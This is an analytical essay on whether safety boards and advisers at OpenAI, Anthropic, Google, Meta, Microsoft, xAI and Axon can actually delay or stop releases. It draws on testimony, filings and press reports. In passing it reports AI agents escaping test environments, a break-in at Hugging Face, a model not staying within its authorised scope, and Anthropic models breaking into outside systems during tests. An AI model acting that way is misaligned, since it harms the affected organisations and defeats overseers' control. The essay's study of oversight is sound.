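Before the dismissal, the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft ran together, came closest to having a veto over releases. It reviewed models and changes to them before release. Its approval was supposed to be compulsory, so on paper it had more power than OpenAI's current advisory group. Former directors and employees have described three occasions on which somebody ignored, misreported or tried to avoid its decision.

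In the best-supported case, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without completing the required review. *The New Yorker*, Hagey's book and Campbell's testimony all describe the episode, although some of them may rely on the same people. Altman did not mention it to the directors during many hours of briefings. McCauley learned of it when an employee took her aside after a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the breach "just was kind of completely ignored".

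Microsoft, one of the two companies that ran the joint board, went ahead without waiting for the board. OpenAI's management then failed to tell its own directors. The joint board may have had a veto, but nothing physically prevented a partner with a copy of the model from using it.

People who think the breach was serious give different reasons. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, Campbell said that the model itself did not present a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed good habits before it had more dangerous models. thezvi thinks the test did lasting harm because it put the idea of Sydney, the erratic persona of an early Microsoft chatbot, into the text that later models learn from. Campbell's reason is the stronger one for judging a safety body, because a company that skips a review when little is at stake gives people some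 reason to doubt that it will wait when a delay is expensive.

In the second case, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one. The story is damaging to Altman, but it also suggests that the joint board took its work seriously, since it did not approve everything put to it. It is less clear whether OpenAI released the other two enhancements anyway. If it did not, the joint board held them back, and the failure was in what Altman told the directors.

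The third case is the most disputed. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman incorrectly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board, which was due to review it. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, which may be the same model, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one.

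These claims are not equally strong. Murati spoke under penalty of perjury, though she now runs a competing company. Molo asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, to assume that Molo's version was true. Schizer replied that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. His reply is an opinion about how boards should behave, not evidence that the review was missed. Murati's account does not establish that the review was missed either. A false statement about legal clearance would have let the model bypass the safety board only if people acted on it, and if she checked with the lawyers before the launch, there was still time to send the model for review.

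The joint board apparently could withhold approval, and did, but it depended on two companies to bring models to it and on Altman to report its decisions accurately to the directors. This arrangement would not meet Rosenbacke and colleagues' requirement that somebody be able to stop a decision in time, because reviewers can't stop a test they haven't been told about.

### The Safety and Security Committee at work

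OpenAI's directors created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, six months after Altman's return. According to OpenAI's announcement, six of the committee's nine original members worked for the company: Altman, the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, led the committee. The members knew the company's models better than any outsider could, but several would have been judging their own departments' work. OpenAI added Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, while Altman was still a member.

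The committee could only make recommendations, and its first task was to spend 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety processes. One of its recommendations was independent oversight, so the first change that can be credited to it was a change to the committee itself. In September 2024 Kolter took over as chair, and OpenAI listed three other members: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. None of them worked for OpenAI, but only Kolter was an academic specialist in AI. The committee was now more independent of the safety teams, but it relied on them more for information.

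The committee's first known release review was of o1, which OpenAI was launching that month. The committee and the full board examined the safety tests and the criteria for passing them. OpenAI reported no change to the model or the launch as a result. The tests may have been reassuring, or the committee, then a few months old, may not have been ready to challenge them.

For the next year there was almost no public evidence about what the committee did with its power to delay a release. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, interviewed Kolter just after the agreements with the attorneys general. Kolter said the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", and that the agreements largely confirmed powers it already had. He declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings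 were confidential.

He answered six months later in court. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models," he testified on 12 May 2026, according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. He said that the committee's requests for information or more data before its final review had also delayed models on many other occasions, and that the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

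Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that a formal body at OpenAI has changed a release decision. He was under oath and had first-hand knowledge, and he volunteered that most of the delays came from ordinary questions, which a witness who only wanted to impress might have left out. But he was describing his own committee's success in a trial where OpenAI was the defendant and its oversight was under attack. He also did not name the models or say how long they were delayed, and a two-day delay would mean much less than a two-month one.

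The committee may be able to influence releases without refusing any, because its requests for data have caused delays. Management need not wait for the Safety Advisory Group's review, but it evidently did wait for the committee's. If managers believe they need the committee's final review before a launch, every unanswered question delays the launch and gives them a reason to bring better evidence to the next meeting.

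The absence of pushback is harder to interpret. Managers may have accepted that the committee had the right to decide. They may also have respected Kolter's judgement, as a follower of Bourdieu would suspect, since he is a well-known researcher who attended OpenAI's launch party in 2015 and can talk to its scientists as an equal. A sceptic would guess that the committee asked only for delays that caused little disruption. The testimony fits all three explanations. Nobody has yet seen a case where the committee wanted a delay, management strongly opposed it and one of them had to give way. Kolter used the word "request" for what the committee did, both in the interview and in court, and no one will know how binding such a request is until management refuses one.

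### Time, staff and two nearly identical boards

At the time of O'Brien's interview, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode and a regular critic of OpenAI, said he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee if it could hire staff and play a robust role. He also thought the new commitments could turn out to be only words on paper. Ten months later, he was one of five signatories to Not For Private Gain's September 2026 report, which still found no public sign that the committee had any staff.

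The committee's part-time members fit its work around other jobs. Kolter runs a university department and D'Angelo runs a company. OpenAI's safety teams produce test results for each major release, and in 2026 the company also had to deal with agents that had escaped their test environments. A few directors can read a summary of all this, but checking whether it is fair takes people who can spend days with the data. Without their own staff, the members have to ask the company's employees to do that checking.

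The nonprofit lacks staff, though it could afford them. Not For Private Gain puts its stake in the company at close to $200 billion, and the company must provide it with staff and resources free of charge. The nonprofit began hiring full-time employees in March 2026, but the known hires were for its grants and general operations, and by September it still had no chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, so the remark may reveal less than it seems to, but a chair who thought of the nonprofit mainly as the company's supervisor would probably have mentioned that role.

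The overlap between the two boards also grew in July 2026, when David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both. When the nonprofit's board has to decide whether to back its committee against the company, most of those voting will also be directors of the company. Vélez and Vince run companies that use OpenAI's products heavily enough for OpenAI to feature them on its website. This does not show that either would vote for a reckless release, and a large customer might be unusually keen on a reliable product.

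Not For Private Gain is a campaign group, and many of its findings rest on a lack of public information. For example, OpenAI could have assigned staff to the committee without announcing it. The group also acknowledges some encouraging evidence, including Kolter's testimony, and rates OpenAI as compliant with its promise that the committee may halt releases. Its most telling question is whether anyone told the committee about the escapes that came before the July break-in at Hugging Face, while the committee might still have been able to act. The group could not establish this. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the break-in.

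### What Paul Christiano's appointment changed

On 9 September 2026 the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. From 2017 to 2021 he led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and he has advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models.

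Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that Christiano is joining the boards of both the company and the nonprofit. But according to the OpenAI Foundation, which is better placed to know, he is a full director only of the nonprofit and will attend the company's board as an observer without a vote. The difference matters legally because, on the Foundation's account, he appears to fill the second nonprofit-only seat that OpenAI had promised the attorneys general, a few weeks before the deadline in late October. If he had joined both boards as a voting director, he would have added to the overlap between them instead.

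He is also the second committee member with the expertise to read a test report critically, and he used to manage the kind of people who write them. That should help the committee detect problems, which is where it is weakest. In Bourdieu's terms, he brings cultural capital and, among safety researchers, a great deal of symbolic capital. An employee with a worrying result may find it easier to approach him than a retired general.

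In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI at roughly 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and stresses that these figures are rough statements of his own beliefs. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on course to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He says his joining is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and he wants outsiders to judge developers by behaviour they can verify.

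If he resigned in protest over a release, journalists and regulators would already know from those statements how dangerous he thought the technology was. His resignation would therefore hurt OpenAI, which gives the company some reason to take his objections seriously. A sceptic would say, and this could also be true, that the same reputation makes him a useful recruit for a company that had just suffered an embarrassing security failure, and that OpenAI benefits as soon as he joins, whatever happens to his advice.

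The appointment leaves other problems unsolved. Every director except Kolter and Christiano still sits on both boards. The Foundation announced no staff for the committee, and Christiano is keeping his government post, so he too will have other work. To avoid a conflict of interest, he will recuse himself in that post from anything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, which is a small loss for the government's testing programme.

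### Two decisions about Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated as having Critical cyber capability. The committee could have halted the release but evidently did not. It may have asked for safeguards or more data first, as Kolter says it often does. If OpenAI followed its framework, Altman or a delegate cleared Astra, and the committee at most let that decision stand.

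OpenAI's decision to slow its training before the release seems cautious. The framework set no safeguard standard for Critical models, however, so any committee member who wanted to object would have had no written standard to hold management to. They would have had to argue that the risk was too high in their own judgement, which is a harder case to make against executives with a finished model.

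OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests, Reuters reported in September 2026, citing *The Wall Street Journal*. In the tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The framework gives this decision to the same person and gives the committee the same power to intervene.

The shelving alone does not show who made the decision, and that matters a good deal. If the safety team's results persuaded Altman, the team had real influence over a major release without any formal authority. If the committee insisted, its approval right stopped a product that the company had planned to sell within weeks, which would be stronger evidence of its power than the delays Kolter described. If Altman acted on his own judgement, the decision is evidence that he was cautious, or that he had just seen the damage an uncontrolled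 agent could do.

The written powers can't explain why the two outcomes differed, because they were the same for both models. The test results probably explain much of the difference. A model that is good at finding security holes can be restricted to selected customers, but it is harder to design a safeguard for one that does not stay within its instructions. Christiano was appointed between the two decisions, which at most suggests that his appointment made a difference. The two formal delays Kolter mentioned in his testimony can't be either of these decisions, because he testified in May.

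### A tally by outcome

The table groups the cases by what happened in the end.

| Outcome | Cases | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The body asked for a delay and met no resistance | Two formal requests by the Safety and Security Committee | Good that they happened: the chair's sworn testimony. Poor on which models, how long and why |
| A question from the body delayed a release | "Many" requests for data by the same committee | The same testimony, with no number |
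| The body acted and had to give way | The board's dismissal of Altman in 2023 | Very good on the events, disputed on the motives |
| Somebody went ahead without the body | Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India | Good: several accounts agree |
| Disputed or incomplete | The GPT-4 enhancements; the model in Murati's testimony | Fair on what Altman said, poor on what OpenAI then released |
| The release went ahead with no known objection | o1; GPT-6 Astra | Good on the release, poor on what the committee asked for |
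| OpenAI stopped the release, but it is unclear who insisted | GPT-6.1 Astra | Press reports of internal tests |

All of the clear failures date from 2023 or earlier, before the committee existed, and the known successes were delays that came after OpenAI had given the committee a written power to delay. This timing fits the view that written powers work, but the demands also differed in size. The committee asked only for more time, a far smaller demand than the one the board lost over, which threatened the chief executive's job. The table is therefore also consistent with the sceptical view that OpenAI's bodies win when little is at stake.

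The two formal delays are also hard to judge without knowing how many releases the committee reviewed. Two out of six would be a demanding record, while two out of forty would be a low rate. A low rate would not necessarily mean the committee was weak, because managers may fix or drop a model they expect it to reject, and might not attribute that decision to the committee.

Concessions by the committee are just as hard to see. Suppose its members think a model needs six more weeks of testing but ask for two because they expect management to resist anything longer. Management agrees at once. The chair could then truthfully testify that the committee had requested a delay and met no resistance, though it had already given up four of the six weeks it wanted. Members might also let a doubtful release pass to keep management's goodwill for opposing a worse one.

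What outsiders learn depends on who had a reason to tell them. Musk's lawyers looked for cases where OpenAI had evaded its safety bodies, and OpenAI had a motive to present cases where it had listened to them. A disagreement that helped neither side would probably not have come up.

Advisory bodies are even harder to place in such a table. OpenAI's well-being council reportedly came into dispute with management over sexual content in ChatGPT. The council could only advise on the subject, so management would break no rule by going ahead against its advice. If management held back, the council would deserve the credit only if its advice had mattered more than the lawyers, the newspapers or the difficulty of checking users' ages.

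## Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI: when advice met management

Musk's lawsuit gave outsiders an unusually good view of OpenAI, but there is less evidence about other developers. It comes from the companies' own policies, Anthropic's papers for its planned stock market listing, leaked documents and New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta. It rarely shows how a dispute developed from the first warning to the final decision.

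### How Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to have stricter safeguards ready before its models reached certain levels of ability. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* quotes the company as writing that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if the safeguards are late.

The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 replaced this pledge with two narrower ones, which remain in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Both concern models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. Under the first, if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk or no longer thinks it has a significant lead. Under the second,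 if every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay until it can match them.

Neither pledge applies when a careless rival is level with Anthropic, which is when a pause would probably harm the company most. Anthropic writes that it would still "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

The procedure for changing the policy dates from October 2024, according to *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If Anthropic followed this procedure, the board approved the rewrite on a proposal from Dario Amodei, who is both chief executive and a director. The trust had a formal voice but could not veto the change. Anthropic's announcement and change log do not record how the directors voted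 or what the trustees advised.

The trust's appointees also do not seem to have held a majority on the board at the time of the rewrite. When Chris Liddell, a former White House official, joined in early 2026, Anthropic listed six directors, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. According to Anthropic, the trust's appointees gained a majority when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board, apparently after the rewrite.

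Anthropic said its danger thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Governments had meanwhile become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build. The research institute RAND thinks that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

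Anthropic's main argument was that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. An executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* adds that when a finding of danger automatically triggers expensive requirements, the people who judge the evidence have an incentive not to find danger.

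Many readers had understood the old policy as a promise. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post that defends the rewrite, one critic recalls more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees said the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses. He argues that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment at any time, and that whether Anthropic would pause really depended on whether its leaders thought a pause was a good idea. Another critic writes that people had made career decisions based on the pledge.

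Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who wrote the post, replies that his earlier writing on such commitments discussed escape clauses for when a less careful rival was close to building a better model. He asks exactly who promised what to whom, and wants people to judge each revision on its merits. He argues that companies will be reluctant to admit mistakes or replace rules that don't work if every change meets with suspicion. A commenter points out that Karnofsky has a financial interest in the company through his marriage to Daniela Amodei.

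The critics seem right about what the old text led people to expect, since an unconditional pledge is very different from one that depends on competitors. Karnofsky may still be right that a lone pause would have done little good. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes a position between them. He thinks Anthropic should stop building larger models and campaign for a general pause, but he also thinks that stopping because of an old promise would have looked like self-sabotage. He expects Anthropic to do what it thinks is right, which leaves outsiders to decide how far to trust its judgement.

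The old policy changed what Anthropic built. To comply with it, the company developed filters that block dangerous questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons, and it activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic says it could do this at a reasonable cost. It withdrew the pledge before reaching the levels where compliance might have meant stopping while others continued, a situation it says had not yet arisen. We therefore don't know whether the company would have kept the pledge in that situation.

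### What the trust has done

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* promised the trust a growing share of board seats, which it was slow to gain. The trustees were due to choose three of five directors by November 2024, but after that date Anthropic still listed only four directors.

By October 2026 the trust could elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a blogger's reading of the company's charter. One of those four seats was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders. Amodei, as chief executive, breaks ties, so until the trustees fill the seat he could in principle win a vote against every director they have appointed, if the other directors chosen by stockholders vote with him.

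Anthropic's trustees cannot dismiss Amodei themselves. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they can only elect and remove their own directors, who could then vote him out. Such a vote also needs support from the staff. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, but he returned within days after most employees threatened to quit.

Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its stock market listing shows that the board has a safety and risk committee made up of Narasimhan and Liddell, according to a Reuters report carried in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Neither is an AI researcher, so they probably depend on the safety staff to interpret test results. The trust is an outside body, but its power over the board has made it easier for an executive to help choose directors. Because the trust controls most of the board, the stock exchange's rules exempt Anthropic from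 having an independent nominating committee, and the company is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* describes a plan under which the seven co-founders will together control 50.1% of the voting power on matters including the election of the remaining directors. This protects Anthropic from investors who want faster releases. It also protects the founders, because a chief executive who disagreed with the trust would need to persuade old colleagues rather than strangers.

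It is still unclear who could overrule the trust. Fortune (2026) reports that a supermajority of investors can end the arrangement. Loops found no such provision in the charter, which requires the trustees' consent to convert the trust's special share into ordinary stock, and concluded that the provision must be in Anthropic's unpublished trust agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trustees. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that the trust can block important decisions, also under undisclosed terms.

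An earlier critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. That objection still has some force, because although the trust has appointed directors, it is not publicly known to have stopped a release, removed a director or opposed management and won. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance in general, not one for AI safety.

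Until the February rewrite, the trustees received reports on a model's abilities and safeguards before Anthropic released it. Now they normally receive a risk report once Amodei and the officer have approved it, and Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months instead of with each model. Two months after the rewrite, however, the company gave the trustees the power to approve or reject the outside reviewers it selects for these reports. This gives the trust some control over who checks the company's reasoning, which could matter more than another briefing.

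In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August, the company announced that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks. Its policy gives Amodei and the officer authority over development, so the decision was probably theirs. It is not publicly known whether the safety team demanded the pause, the trustees asked for it or Amodei needed any persuading. The new policy's two pledges did not require the pause, and Anthropic had just seen what could go wrong, so the episode is better evidence of what its leaders wanted than of anyone's power over them.

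### Google's nine-day council

Google's best-known outside body, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, never met. Google announced the eight-member council on 26 March 2019 and planned four meetings that year to discuss questions such as facial recognition and fairness. The council could only advise. Its members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

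More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove James over her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. On 4 April, Google told the news site Vox that it was ending the council, which could not work as planned "in the current environment".

Employees with no formal say in the matter ended an official body in nine days, but they gained no better way of influencing Google's products. They objected to a member of the council, not to its lack of power, so a board with a veto could have failed in the same way. Google may also have set up the council for its reputation and dropped it once it became embarrassing, as sceptics could argue.

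Google's internal panels have left a little more evidence of their decisions. Reuters reported in September 2021 that Google's cloud business had turned down a financial company's proposal to use AI in deciding whom to lend to, after weeks of internal discussion about racial and gender bias. Google also blocked new features for analysing emotions. The panels that made these decisions consisted of executives and other senior staff, and the account came from the companies' own ethics chiefs, who had reason to describe their successes. Still, a panel refused a paying customer without any public scandal, which is some evidence against a strictly sceptical view of such panels, although the revenue at stake was probably small by Google's standards.

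Google DeepMind's current councils are harder to assess, because nobody has publicly shown that either of the two it has described caused a model to be delayed, altered or cancelled. The chairs of its Responsibility and Safety Council include the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim. Its AGI Safety Council, which recommends safety measures, is led by Shane Legg, one of the company's founders. Legg's position gives that council access to the top of the company, regardless of the council's formal rules.

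### Who approved Meta's chatbot rules

Documents from Meta show who approved a rule and who rejected advice. In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors which chatbot behaviour to treat as acceptable. It allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards, as had its chief ethicist.

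Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. It removed the examples after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said they were erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, and acknowledged that Meta had enforced its rules against such conversations inconsistently.

The chief ethicist's approval suggests that an ethics officer's participation is not enough to make a review useful. The officer may have objected to the passage and lost, or may have missed it among 200 pages. Either way, the approval made the document look more careful than it was. An employee who doubted the rule would have seen that the lawyers and the ethicist had already accepted it.

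Internal Meta messages from early 2024 suggest that some staff did object to the chatbots. New Mexico filed the messages in court as part of a lawsuit over children's safety brought by its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, and Reuters reported on them in January 2026. Child safety staff had warned against chatbot companions for romantic role play, particularly where a character was under 18. According to a summary of a February 2024 meeting, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wanted Meta to be less restrictive than staff proposed. In another message, an employee wrote that colleagues had pushed hard to let parents turn the chatbots off, but that managers of the AI group had refused and said this was Zuckerberg's decision.

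Stone accused the state of selecting documents to give a false picture. He said the same documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create under-age characters for romance.

The two accounts are compatible, because Zuckerberg could have accepted the strictest limits and still rejected other advice. The message about parental controls is an employee's report of what managers said he wanted, so it is weaker evidence than a written order from him would be. The managers may have used his name to end an argument, but even then the staff lost because everyone believed he had the last word. He also controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so directors who sided with the staff could not have removed him.

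Publicity led to more changes than the staff had. In October 2025, after the Reuters report and inquiries from senators and the Federal Trade Commission, Meta announced controls that would let parents block private chats with its AI characters. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to the characters while it prepared a new version. The Straits Times reported that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve wider concerns about children's safety, and that the company had for years resisted shareholders who raised the subject at annual meetings.

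The Indian news outlet ETV Bharat reported in September 2026 that Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed the launch of one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. He mentioned the delay while implying that the industry did not need a general slowdown, so he had a reason to present it favourably. It is not clear who first proposed the delay, so on the public evidence it was Zuckerberg's decision.

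### One decision each at Microsoft and xAI

The clearest Microsoft case comes from the same 2021 Reuters report. The company had software that could imitate a person's voice, which could restore speech to people who had lost it but could also fake a politician's words. An internal panel for sensitive uses allowed Microsoft to sell it with restrictions, including checks that the speaker had consented. Ethics staff elsewhere similarly won stricter limits on a disputed product. Natasha Crampton, who led Microsoft's responsible AI work, described the case to Reuters, so the product team's side is missing.

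There is no comparable account of an advisory body at xAI. The best-documented decision came after people used its Grok chatbot to produce sexualised images of real people, including children, around the start of 2026. Regulators in Britain and California opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. In January, X, the social network owned by the same company, limited image generation on the site to paying users, then announced that it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

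CNN reported, citing an unnamed source, that Musk had been unhappy about restrictions on Grok's image tool before the scandal. Three members of xAI's small safety team left at about the same time. If the source is right, Musk opposed the limits until governments acted, but one anonymous account does not establish what advice he received.

### Axon's drone

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had an outside ethics board that was more experienced than most. In 2019 the company followed the board's advice not to put facial recognition on its cameras. The board could not veto a product, but its members included well-known academics and critics of the police, and it published its reports.

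In the spring of 2022, the board voted eight to four against a limited trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers. On 24 May, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a plan to develop such drones for use against school shooters. The board had not reviewed this much larger plan. Members later wrote that, before the announcement, they had pleaded with the company to pull back.

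Within days, nine members, a majority of the board, resigned, and Smith paused the project. The resignations and the public criticism came so close together that it is hard to say which mattered more. Like the outside adviser in the invented example, the members had more power over the company by resigning than by voting, though they could use that power only once.

Axon later formed a new advisory body, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. In December 2025, the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, had begun testing Axon body cameras with facial recognition, which the company had declined to use six years earlier. Smith described the trial as early research, not a product launch. Barry Friedman, the law professor who had chaired the old board, worried that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate. Axon could argue that the technology had improved since 2019.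 Following the old board's advice for years had not made it binding, and most of the people who gave it had left by the time of the trial.

### Written power, exposure and the executive's own view

The table leaves out cases where too little is known about either the advice or the decision.

| Case | Advisers' formal power | Publicity before the outcome | Chief executive's apparent view | Outcome |
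|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause pledge, 2026 | Trust: to be consulted. Board: to approve | Little | For the change | Anthropic dropped the pledge |
| Google's lending project | Panel of senior staff could refuse | None known | Unknown | Google refused the customer |
| Microsoft's voice software | Panel could set conditions | None known | Unknown | Sale with restrictions |
| Meta's parental controls, 2024 | To advise | None | Against, according to staff | Meta did not introduce them |
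| Meta's parental controls, 2025 | To advise | Heavy | Unknown | Meta announced them |
| xAI's image tool | No known body | Heavy | Against limits, according to one source | xAI restricted the tool |
| Axon's drone | To advise | Heavy | For the drone | Axon paused the project |

The outcome followed the chief executive's view in the cases where that view is known and there was little publicity. In the two cases where he seems to have wanted the riskier course but changed direction, at Axon and xAI, he did so after a public outcry. None of these cases shows a body using a written power to block something the chief executive is known to have wanted. OpenAI's two formal delays come closest, but nobody outside the company knows how much Altman minded them.

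The Google and Microsoft panels are the best evidence here for formal authority. They worked without publicity and could refuse a sale or attach conditions to it. But managers sat on them, so they are examples of executives restraining other parts of the business. A chief executive may be much more willing to let such a panel turn down a bank's project than to let it delay the company's main product.

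The sample also exaggerates the importance of publicity, because journalists and courts mostly uncover disputes that went badly. The chief executive's own view also depends partly on the advice he receives. If a safety lead persuades him in private, outsiders will think the decision was his all along, so the table probably understates advisers' influence.

Publicity is a poor substitute for a veto. At Meta and xAI it came after people had used the products, and at Google in 2019 it ended the advisory body. Its effect can also fade, as Axon's return to facial recognition suggests. Publicity also depends on access to the facts. Reuters needed a leaked document, New Mexico needed a court's power to obtain Meta's messages, and Axon's board could object in public only because its members knew about the drone.

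## Who holds the information on which a decision rests

Journalists and courts needed documents before they could put any pressure on Meta, and people inside a company likewise need information to influence its decisions. The safety team has run the tests, so it knows things about a model that the chief executive doesn't, and the chief executive knows things that the directors don't. Formal authority over a release is of little use to someone who can't tell a safe model from a dangerous one, and an adviser who can may end up making the decision.

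### How an adviser without a veto can decide

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over what the organisation does. In their model, a superior has formal authority and a subordinate can only make proposals. Either can investigate the options, which takes time and effort. Some options are bad enough that neither would want to choose blindly.

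Aghion and Tirole wrote about organisations in general, so applying their model to an AI developer is only an illustration. Suppose a chief executive (the superior) and a safety team (the subordinate) must decide what to do about a new AI system. The chief executive works out the best option with probability E, and the team does so with probability e. If he works it out, he does what he thinks best, whatever the team proposes. If only the team works it out, he follows its proposal, as long as their interests overlap enough for that to be better for him than doing nothing. The team therefore decides with probability (1−E)e.

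E might be 0.3 for a busy chief executive, and e might be 0.6 for a well-staffed team. The team then decides in 42% of cases (0.7 × 0.6), although it has no formal authority. If the chief executive starts supervising the team closely and E rises to 0.8, its share falls to 12% (0.2 × 0.6).

This second calculation assumes that the team investigates as hard as before, but in Aghion and Tirole's model it would investigate less. The team's work affects the decision only when the chief executive doesn't already know what he wants, so close supervision makes the work less worthwhile. If, for example, the burden of the work rises with the square of e, the team's best level of effort is proportional to 1−E, and e drops from 0.6 to about 0.17.

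| Situation | E | e | Team decides | Nobody knows the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy chief executive | 0.3 | 0.6 | 42% | 28% |
| Close supervision, same effort by the team | 0.8 | 0.6 | 12% | 8% |
| Close supervision, less effort by the team | 0.8 | 0.17 | 3% | 17% |

The last column probably matters most for safety. Close supervision still lowers the chance that nobody understands the model, from 28% to 17%, but this is a much smaller improvement than the chief executive might expect. Aghion and Tirole show that a superior can sometimes do better by giving the subordinate formal authority, because the subordinate then investigates more, though the superior loses some control. For an AI developer, this would be an argument for letting the safety team delay a release even if the chief executive trusts his own judgement.

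The real effect could be smaller, because safety researchers may care about finding dangers even if their advice doesn't determine any decisions. But one applied scientist told interviewers that it is hard to keep looking for problems in a product after hearing that the findings won't matter.

### A veto without the facts

The same formula suggests how a committee with a veto can have little power. Suppose a board committee of part-time directors has formal authority over a release but works out the best option by itself only 5% of the time, while management does so 90% of the time. When only management has worked out the best option, the committee approves what management proposes because it has no basis for choosing anything else. Management therefore decides in 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86%, of cases.

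An uninformed committee can also refuse to approve anything until it learns more. In the model, this makes sense if the directors' interests differ so much from management's that the directors would rather do nothing than accept management's proposal. In practice, even a fairly trusting committee can use the threat of refusal to get information, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee seems to have done with its requests for data. An advisory board could ask the same questions, but management wouldn't have to answer them before launching.

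However, the committee has to know what to ask for. If it requests the results of a cyberattack test, it will not learn about an incident that nobody has mentioned to the directors.

### How much a biased adviser can say

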